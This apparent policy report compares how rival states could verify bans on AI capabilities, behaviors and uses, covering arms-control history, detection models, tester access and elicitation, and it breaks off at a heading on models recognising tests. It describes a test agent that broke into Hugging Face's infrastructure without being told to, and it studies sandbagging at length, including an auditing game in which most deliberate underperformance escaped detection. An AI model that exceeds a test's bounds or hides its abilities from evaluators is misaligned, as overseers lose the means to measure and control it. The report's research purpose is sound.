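# Verifying AI prohibitions between rival states: capabilities, behaviors and uses compared

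## What do the three kinds of prohibition forbid, and what is verification?

An artificial intelligence (AI) prohibition is a rule that forbids states, companies or individuals from building a certain kind of AI system, letting one act in a certain way, or using one for a certain purpose. Some already exist in domestic law, such as the ban on public social scoring in the European Union's AI Act. Prohibitions between states are harder because no court or police force has authority over the parties, so each must check for itself that the others are complying. Verification is the process by which one state judges from evidence whether another is keeping an agreement. The evidence available depends a good deal on what the agreement forbids, and current proposals forbid quite different things.

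Much of the current vocabulary comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 22, 2025 appeal signed by more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organizations. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning non-negotiable prohibitions, with robust enforcement.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website explaining the thinking behind the appeal, divides red lines into unacceptable uses, which limit people, and unacceptable behaviors, which limit how systems are designed. For example, a red line on use would forbid anyone from deploying AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if a system is technically able to do it. The matching red line on behavior would require that the system never monitor public streets, even if its user asks. Other proposals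 restrict the capability itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that states could ban AI able to produce chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or place it under state command.

A capability prohibition bans building or keeping an AI system that can do a specified thing, whether or not it ever does it. A behavior prohibition bans a system from doing a specified thing of its own accord, such as copying itself without permission. A use prohibition bans people or states from using AI for a specified purpose, such as deciding on a nuclear launch. The behavioral lines in the OECD essay are broader, since they also cover a system that obeys a forbidden order. This report classes ordered acts as uses because they raise the question, for a rival state, of who gave the order.

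### One subject under three bans

Suppose two states want to keep AI out of cyberattacks on each other. They could ban any model able to break into well-defended networks. A model would violate the ban from the day training gave it that ability, possibly before its developer noticed, and for as long as anyone kept a copy, even an unused one. No victim would report the violation, because the model need not have been used against anyone. The most direct evidence would come from having the model attack a well-defended practice network to see how far it gets, which requires access to the model. The computing power used in training is weaker evidence, which can suggest that a model with this ability might exist.

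The two states could instead ban AI systems from breaking into networks without an instruction to do so. A violation would be an event with a time, a place and usually a victim, and the evidence would be in the victim's network records, the operator's logs and incident reports. Something close to such a violation happened in the summer of 2026. As Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* recounts, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking ability and got inside the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and shut it out five days before OpenAI realized its own test was the source. Given that delay, OpenAI evidently had not ordered the break-in, but an outsider with only the victim's logs could not have been sure of that. To prove a violation of a behavior prohibition,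 an inspector needs records of what people told the system to do as well as what it did.

A third option is to ban governments from ordering break-ins by AI. The violation is a human decision. The owner of a network can find traces of an intrusion, and sometimes signs that an AI system carried it out, but the order exists in government messages and tasking documents and in the memories of the people involved. Evidence of the order comes mostly from intelligence, such as an intercepted call, a defector, or a pattern of targets that serves one government's interests. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions as unverifiable, because another state can observe only their consequences. A use prohibition can therefore be verified only to the extent that the forbidden purpose leaves traces.

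To the victim, an intrusion into a power grid can look the same whether it was carried out by an AI agent that strayed from a test, an agent following a general's orders, or human hackers using no AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from US and Chinese security experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Under a use prohibition, the accused government has the obvious defense that the system acted on its own, but the same statement would admit a violation of a behavior prohibition.

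The three prohibitions also differ in how much they forbid. If no model can break into a hardened network, none will do so unprompted or on orders, so a capability prohibition that held would make the other two unnecessary for that act. It would also rule out useful work, since a model that can find a weakness in a network can help the network's owner fix it. A behavior prohibition lets each state keep a capable model and use it against the other. A use prohibition also lets states keep the model, but whether it is used in an attack depends on a human decision.

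### How developers make and run a model

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model on specialized chips and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of that data. The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples or with rewards for success at tasks such as programming. This later training takes far less computing power but can still change what the model does. Developers call it fine-tuning when it adapts a finished model. When Harack and colleagues wrote, creating the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, while making a small modification to a published model cost thousands of dollars on consumer hardware. Developers had also begun to spread a single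 training run over several data centers, so an inspector at one site might see only part of it.

Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, concludes that many of their properties are hard to verify even for the companies that built them, and that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify those workings to an outside party. Developers therefore test what the model does. A capability test measures what the model can do when testers try to get its best performance through prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for the act in question. These tests correspond roughly to capability and behavior prohibitions, respectively.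 A use prohibition forbids someone's decision, so no test of a model corresponds to it.

A developer can then deploy the model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet, by using the model only inside the company (internal deployment), or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. Software around the model can turn it into an agent, which acts in many steps with little supervision, by giving it a browser, a command line and a long-term goal. The same weights may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous as an agent with network access, so a test result applies to a model with a particular set of tools.

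Much of the work on verification concerns computing power, or compute, even when the worry is a model's abilities or a government's plans. This is because weights and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical and the largest installations are big enough to notice. A single manufacturer, TSMC, also makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the Scientific Advisory Board.

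### What verification consists of

Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance and "Verifier" for the party that assesses it. In arms control, these are the inspected state and the inspecting state, and under some agreements each party has both roles. They assume that the inspected state is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, meaning that it follows the procedures only where it expects that cheating would be caught.

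In everyday speech, "verification" covers several activities. Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as a sensor's record of traffic leaving a data center. Officials then judge compliance by deciding whether the evidence shows a breach of the agreement's actual terms and whether they are sure enough to act on it. This standard has never required certainty. In 1988, when the Senate was considering the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, US Secretary of State George Shultz told senators that no verification is absolute and that the treaty's layers of procedures were good enough.

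Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an act, not just that it happened. It matters more for some kinds of ban than others. An inspector who finds a forbidden model in a state's data center knows more or less whose it is, but a state that finds an intruder in its own network may not know who is responsible. Harack and colleagues give this as one reason why cyberattacks are common and open wars between states are rare, because an aggressor that can hide its identity has less punishment to fear.

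Enforcement is what other states do about a violation, from protesting to imposing sanctions or worse. Harack and colleagues argue that cooperation between rivals requires both verification and enforcement, because detection doesn't deter violations that have no consequences. Much of the technical literature doesn't cover enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for international AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was policing its own companies properly.

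A state can gather some evidence about a rival without the rival's help. Satellites can photograph a data center and its power lines, and spies and signals interception can supply more. This is called unilateral verification, and its technical part is known in arms control as national technical means. It has sometimes been enough. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century had no inspectors, because nobody thought a battleship could be built in secret. For AI, Harack and colleagues expect unilateral methods to show roughly how much a rival has invested in chips and power, but only occasionally the details of what the chips compute. Checking those details calls for cooperative verification, in which the inspected state opens sites, answers questions or installs equipment. The access that proves compliance may also expose secrets a rival could exploit.

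Cooperation usually starts with a declaration, which can be incorrect, because something it lists is not as described, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. Lecture slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pair correctness with assurance that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material, and completeness with assurance that it has no undeclared material. Checking for undeclared material became more prominent after inspectors uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq in 1991. The IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). In 1997 the board approved a model protocol that widened the agency's powers to look for clandestine activity, according to the IAEA's bulletin.

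The same gap exists for AI. Two states might exchange lists of their most capable models and test every one, but the results would cover only the models listed. An unlisted model on undeclared chips would violate a capability prohibition just as much, and testing the listed models would not reveal it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, likewise treats compliance and comprehensiveness as separate things to verify.

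### From a goal to a checkable claim

"No AI cyberattacks" is a goal, which an inspector cannot check until it is turned into specific claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere published the paper on November 24, 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, a group that convenes scientists from both countries.

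The first requirement is a definition precise enough to test. The OECD essay recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It gives "power-seeking" as a hard case, since a system that acquires more computing power may just be doing its job well. Self-replication without human approval is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions.

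For cyberattack, the capability goal might become a claim that no declared model gets through an agreed series of practice networks after testers from both sides have spent two weeks helping it. The behavior goal might become a duty to keep tamper-proof logs of every agent's outside connections and report any unauthorized intrusion within a day. The use goal might become a claim that a state's military cyber units have no access to certain models. Each is narrower than its goal, and a state could honor it to the letter and still cheat by using an undeclared model, running an agent where nobody keeps logs, or having an officer rent access through a front company.

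Negotiators can also choose a claim about something else because it is easier to check. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent the premature development of AI far beyond human ability by limiting the amount of computation in a training run, which inspectors would check by tracking chips. A more modest claim is about how a developer divides its chips between training models and running them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify this now or in the near future. For export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates three things that an authority might want to know: where a chip is, who is using it, and whether the purpose is prohibited. An approved company can use a chip in an approved location for a prohibited purpose, so verifying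 the first two does not establish the third.

The three approaches of Shih and colleagues match families of tools that other authors describe. One of the three, oversight, relies on people with access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to their systems. Auditors can ask follow-up questions and notice things nobody thought to put in a treaty, but rival states would first have to agree on which auditors to let in.

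Proof-based methods reduce the need for that trust. In the basic scheme, as Lawfare describes it, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. In principle, a state could use this to show how its model scored on a rival's hacking test without handing over the weights. Dong adds in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took, which is the sort of evidence needed to verify a behavior prohibition. A proof covers only the model and computation that went into it, so it does not help with a model the state never declared.

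Infrastructure-based methods verify compliance through the chips, power supply and network cables. The Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that could report how much energy chips draw and how much data passes between them, but not what they are computing. More ambitious designs would build verification into the chips themselves. The Board found no consensus on whether such hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the least optimistic thought it was impossible.

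## When will rivals accept an agreement, and what makes it checkable?

A method of checking a rival is useful only if the rival allows it, and most of the time rivals do not. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why. In principle, two rivals could negotiate the outcome their arms race would produce and save the expense, which was about $2.7 trillion for the world's militaries in 2016. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go anywhere.

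States refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows an enemy how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let the inspecting state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. When this transparency-security tradeoff is severe, any access that would satisfy the inspecting state would endanger the inspected one.

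### How the tradeoff blocks a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arming state may build weapons in secret, and a monitoring state offers it concessions for not doing so. In each round the arming state can spend an amount k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. An agreement without inspections is possible if

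δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the total value the two states gain by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward. W is what the arming state could expect once armed, V is what it could expect under punishment, and δ is a number below 1 that makes future rounds count for less. The left side is the reward a cheater would lose, weighted by the chance that its attempt is discovered, either through monitoring or because the new weapons appear. The right side is the expected gain from the attempt minus its cost.

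Satellites and spies may make τ high enough on their own. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors, which raises τ but can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than the arming state can safely give.

Without the tradeoff, the two states could always agree, however much there was to gain by cheating. The arming state could grant more access, at no loss to itself, until the other side would catch almost any attempt to cheat. For AI, this is a good reason to invest in proof-based methods that reveal only whether a model passed a test.

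The history fits the model fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told airliners from bombers, as they had in Germany after 1919. But Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

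Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programs and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them itself. A later proposal limited access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. The treaty followed in 1987. Coe and Vaynman selected these cases rather than surveying every negotiation, so the cases are better evidence that the tradeoff can block an agreement than of how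 often it is the main obstacle.

### Distinguishability and integration

The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI two properties that Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe described in 2023. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form from its civilian form or, for a prohibition, the banned form from the permitted one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert one form into the other. If distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look more closely. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. If integration is high, close inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

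Civilian nuclear fuel production is hard to distinguish from weapons production, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But enriched uranium has few uses, and states have accepted intrusive inspections because a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Ships, by contrast, are used widely in both trade and war, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter by sight.

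Antisatellite weapons are difficult in both respects. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both superpowers relied on satellites for many military and civilian purposes. In the talks of the late 1970s, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to add the US Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of negotiation failed. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 armament technologies and found almost no agreements on those that were both indistinguishable and integrated. They call this combination a dead zone and expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest regulating actions, whose effects other states can observe, and accepting that any response will come after the damage.

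Of the three kinds of AI prohibition, a capability prohibition falls most clearly in the dead zone. A model that can break into a hardened network and one that cannot are both files of numbers running on the same chips, and a little more training might turn one into the other. The same general-purpose model may also write commercial software and analyze intelligence, so testers with deep access could learn about much more than the banned capability. A specialized system would be less integrated but not necessarily easier to distinguish from a permitted one, since a system designed to invent toxins would look a lot like one designed to find drugs.

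Daley places a large training run between a missile silo and a biology laboratory in ease of verification. The cluster of chips is easy to see, but it may serve research, business and the military at once.

Behavior prohibitions do better on distinguishability if the behavior was recorded. For example, few legitimate AI products copy themselves to outside servers without permission. But the records that show whether a human approved the copying may also contain customers' data or military plans, so integration is high. Warships have roughly the same combination, but a spy can see a battleship from outside the shipyard and can't read a server log from outside the data center.

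Whether rivals will accept a use prohibition, and whether they can check it, depends on the use. AI that decides on a nuclear launch would have one narrow military role, which in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme should make inspection tolerable. But that role is inside the nuclear command system, whose secrets a state guards more closely than almost any others. Coe and Vaynman give this problem more weight because they consider what other secrets an inspector would find at the same site. Distinguishability is also low, because a launch system in which AI makes the decision may look the same from outside as one in which an officer does. AI surveillance of a city uses visible cameras, but the same cameras may also be used to manage traffic.

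### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if the other side catches it, and gets zero if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. The state does better by complying when this value is negative, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L).

If L and G are both 10, the inspecting state needs a better than 50 percent chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. If G rises to 100 while L stays at 10, it needs a better than 91 percent chance. A government that expects an AI lead to be decisive is in roughly the second case or a more extreme one, such as a G of 1,000, where the threshold is 99 percent. A verification system that misses one violation in five would deter cheating in the first case but fail badly in the second.

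L is also unlikely to stay fixed. If a state completes a decisive AI system before anyone finds out, its rivals may no longer be able to punish it, so they need to detect the work early. The threat of punishment also deters a state only if it expects others to act on what they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act seriously on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that reluctance cut L from 10 to 2, the threshold for a G of 10 would rise from 50 to 83 percent. For hard-to-trace acts such as cyberattacks, p must be the chance that the victim identifies the culprit, which may be much lower than the chance that it notices the attack.

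The gain from cheating also differs between prohibitions. A state that secretly builds a banned model may acquire a lasting advantage, whereas it gets little from letting its own AI systems copy themselves without permission. If the gain from undetected cheating (G) is 1 and the loss from being caught (L) is 10, a detection chance of about 9 percent is enough to deter cheating. A limit can also need less monitoring than a total ban because it reduces the gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman observe that an agreement allowing a capable state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, since a few hidden weapons would matter less.

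In Coe and Vaynman's model, enough harmless access can deter any amount of temptation, so a very large G does not by itself rule out an agreement. In practice, however, a very large G requires so much access that the inspected state is likely to refuse. Daley argues that a state confident of winning a decisive and durable lead has no reason to join in the first place. He therefore expects monitoring to be most plausible while neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

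### Proving that something is absent

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder because a rival can always suspect a hidden model, site or team. Harack and colleagues describe ways to reduce this problem.

Besides checking that declarations are correct and complete, inspectors can take advantage of the limited supply of computing power. The more chips they account for, the fewer remain for a hidden project. If a state is known to have a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for what 950,000 of them are doing, any hidden project has to run on the other 50,000, plus whatever chips the state has made or bought in secret.

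This helps most with violations that need many chips, such as training a large model from scratch. It helps much less with fine-tuning an existing model or running a few copies for a forbidden purpose, because either could fit within the unexplained remainder.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections in Iraq failed because letting inspectors in was dangerous for Saddam, not because inspections could never prove a negative, as some scholars have claimed. In their view, inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site continuously, at small cost compared with the war, and after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group did establish that the weapons programs had ended. The argument applies only partly to AI, because weapons programs need sites and equipment, while a trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a storage device and keep in a drawer.

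### Three inspections or seven

Some doubt always remains, so governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

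Both sides' numbers had changed during the negotiations. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three inspections in August 1960 after the United States suggested 20, then withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies". In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the U.S. State Department's official history, traces this belief to informal conversations held without an interpreter. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten in those conversations. The United States came down to seven in February 1963. That July, Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

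American negotiators had earlier insisted that any inspection quota rest on scientific facts rather than on a political decision. Science accounted for some of the change in the proposed quotas. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published in March 1963, argued that advances in seismology had made the American demand appear unwarranted. But seismologists could not derive a quota of seven or three from their instruments. Daley describes each number as a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept.

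He takes this lesson from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose *The Politics of Verification* examines test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. It finds that prevailing American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. One dispute concerned a real method of evasion, exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the signal. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of it as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheater would risk. Both sides had technical arguments, but the evidence could not settle how much risk was acceptable. An article with the same main title, *The politics of verification* (1993), is harsher. It concludes that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness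 of several administrations to limit testing.

Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes trouble only because the tradeoff is usually severe, so neither side will permit enough monitoring to satisfy the other's hawks. The test-ban dispute gives some support to both views. Khrushchev said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, but he had been willing to allow three, and it is hard to believe that four more would have exposed much more sensitive secrets.

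### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that for AI these problems make each other worse. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors observe it. This is weaker than a cap, since development continues and each side gains only warning of what the other is doing.

Better AI analysis can help catch cheating but also leave fewer terms that both sides would accept. Monitors would receive reports on how each state used its chips. By combining a series of these reports with satellite images, hiring records and publications, an AI system could infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. A rival could also store the reports and might learn more from them years later with better AI. The inspected state therefore restricts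 what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents in the other country cite this doubt to call for stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

No measured case supports this argument about incentives, and the missile sensor of the 1980s is a counterexample, because better technology revealed less and made a treaty possible. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it conjecture whether this can be achieved against a hostile government, and he expects his proposals to slow the loop rather than end it.

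### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, rated several types of AI agreement in 2025, both as things stood then and after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve so fast that a given amount of computing power yields far more capable models.
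- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes.
- Treaties may have to regulate even those secret uses in detail.

| Example of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years' effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
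| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The rating for data centers is the most encouraging, but it depends on governments paying for new equipment and allowing it into their facilities. The rating also concerns whether a computation followed a rule, which doesn't settle whether every capability prohibition can be verified. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size and still not know what the finished model can do. AI in weapons remains difficult to verify because weapons are mobile and secret, and a state would have to expose some of its most sensitive equipment to show how the AI behaves. These assessments are expert judgments rather than results from a working system.

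### Agreements without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has never had a verification system. It is a clear exception to the statement by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, that international agreements require verification. They go on to make a weaker claim, that verification makes agreement much more likely.

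According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted this partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Britain and the United States thought biological weapons less useful than chemical ones, and President Nixon reportedly saw little need for germs as a deterrent when he had nuclear weapons. In the formula, G was small. The same governments would not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades.

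According to Daley, later attempts to add verification to the biological convention failed amid disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls. Meanwhile, other states had no reliable way to resolve their suspicions. Chayes (2021) recounts in *Arms Control and Verification* that an anthrax epidemic in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk went unexplained until relations thawed and Moscow released more information.

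In a more recent book, Vaynman finds that states sometimes choose light monitoring. When a leadership change or unrest makes a rival's politics uncertain, states that had relied on an informal understanding may put it in writing as a hedge, with little monitoring. States that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification.

Rivals could therefore accept some AI prohibitions without much verification. Governments have their own reasons to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons or copying itself out of their control, and a rival's secret violation would not necessarily leave those governments much weaker. A ban on the most capable models is closer to the chemical case, and will remain so as long as governments believe a cheater might gain a decisive lead.

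## Can outside testing show that a model lacks a banned capability?

Suppose two rival states have banned any model that can break into a well-defended network, and one of them submits a model for inspection. The two sides have to agree on a threshold and a set of tests. The inspectors then have to obtain the model, bring out its best performance, score it, and establish that the model they tested is the one in use. The result is fairly clear if the model breaks in, but if it fails, the inspectors have to judge whether it lacks the ability or whether they didn't find a way to make it succeed.

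### Agreeing on a threshold

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer task that resembles it, gets the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates to the real harm. For a ban on hacking ability, the measure might be how many hardened networks a model could breach in a month, and the safer task would be a series of practice networks. The two states could accept the scores but disagree about the extrapolation, because real networks have human defenders and practice networks often don't.

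The states could allow for this by setting the threshold below the level they fear. If a model that clears the eighth of ten practice networks would be dangerous, the treaty might ban any model that clears the fifth. But a wider margin bans more models that are useful for defending networks.

The states also have to agree on the number of attempts. Suppose a model gets into a hardened network once in every 100 tries. If inspectors make 50 attempts, they have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. They need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. A 99 percent failure rate would matter little to a military that can run thousands of copies of the model.

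### What each level of access adds

How much testers can find out depends on what the developer lets them do with the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Access | What testers can do | What it adds | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finds the more obvious abilities | Relatively little |
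| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers and some internal activity | Brings out abilities that queries miss and gives more accurate estimates | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | Also see and alter all of the model's internal activity and choose how fine-tuning works | Can uncover dangerous abilities that queries miss entirely | Reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

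Companies train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so an inspector who asks a public model to attack a network may learn only that it refuses. Even a black-box capability test needs a version without this training or the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Grey-box access also helps testers detect rare successes, because they can see how likely a certain answer was and don't have to wait for it to appear.

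Testers need time as well as access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems because they have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer inspection.

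Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with measures from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised rooms. These measures work well when the tester is a firm that the developer can sue or stop hiring, but they are much weaker when the tester works for a rival government whose intelligence agencies would like the model's weights.

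### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Users often keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after its release. Harack and colleagues therefore say that a test result is always a lower bound on what the model can do, but a capability prohibition needs an upper bound.

Elicitation research tries to set an upper limit on what a model can do by making the test more favorable to the model than any situation it will meet later. One part of this approach is to have testers stand in for the people who might use the model. If the testers are more numerous and more skilled than those users, their best result should be at least as high. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists.

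This comparison is much less favorable in a treaty inspection, where the testers have to stand in for the inspected state. That state may have thousands of engineers who know the model better than the inspectors do and can keep working on it after they leave. New tools and training methods can also make an old model more capable. Redwood Research limits its argument to a fixed model in a fixed setting and suggests repeating the tests as methods improve.

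A model may score below its true ability on a test, which is called sandbagging when it is deliberate. To address this, testers fine-tune the model on some examples of the dangerous task and score it on others. The new score will be close to the model's best if two assumptions hold. First, a model that underperforms on the scored examples must also underperform on the training examples, where training can correct it. Second, the training must remove the underperformance.

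Both assumptions can fail. If testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training, the model might hold back on only one of the other five, and the training would not affect that behavior. Training also works only if someone can demonstrate or recognize good performance. When a model is better than its teachers, or succeeds by methods that no human would use, copying human demonstrations may make it worse. A model might also avoid its best strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question.

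### The sandbagging contest

Researchers can study that question by building models that they know underperform and asking other people to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a contest, run by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or score below their real ability, on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team had given two of them odd behaviors that might arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

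In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, study their answers and use deception probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it judged fit for deployment turned out to be a sandbagger. The probes had flagged that model, but they also gave false alarms on others, so the team did not rely on them.

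In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one of the honest models, but it stopped suspecting the other sandbagger, which it had correctly suspected before. It finished with two of five models right, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

The sandbagging model that escaped detection is the more worrying one for a ban on hacking ability, because it underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles. Fine-tuning it on other tasks did not improve its puzzle score, and the team ran out of time to train it on the puzzles themselves. Taylor and colleagues later found that training it on a single worked example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

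Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the relevant task brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by 10 points, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they rely on a test of dangerous capabilities. For the longer term, they call for research into whether a model could resist the training and into more reliable methods of detection.

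The recommendation suits a capability prohibition, since inspectors need to know what the model can do, not prove that anyone tried to deceive them. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. In one test, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded the same way. After being shown one winning game, most of them won nearly every time, because they could repeat the moves. A treaty would need to specify how much training inspectors may do before an ability they find no longer counts against the state that built the model.

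The contest had only one blue team and a few models, so it gives no reliable detection rate. The red team had planted the underperformance, which may be easier to remove than a strategy a model developed on its own. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended work such as scientific research, testers may have no correct demonstrations to train the model on.

### Models that recognize a test

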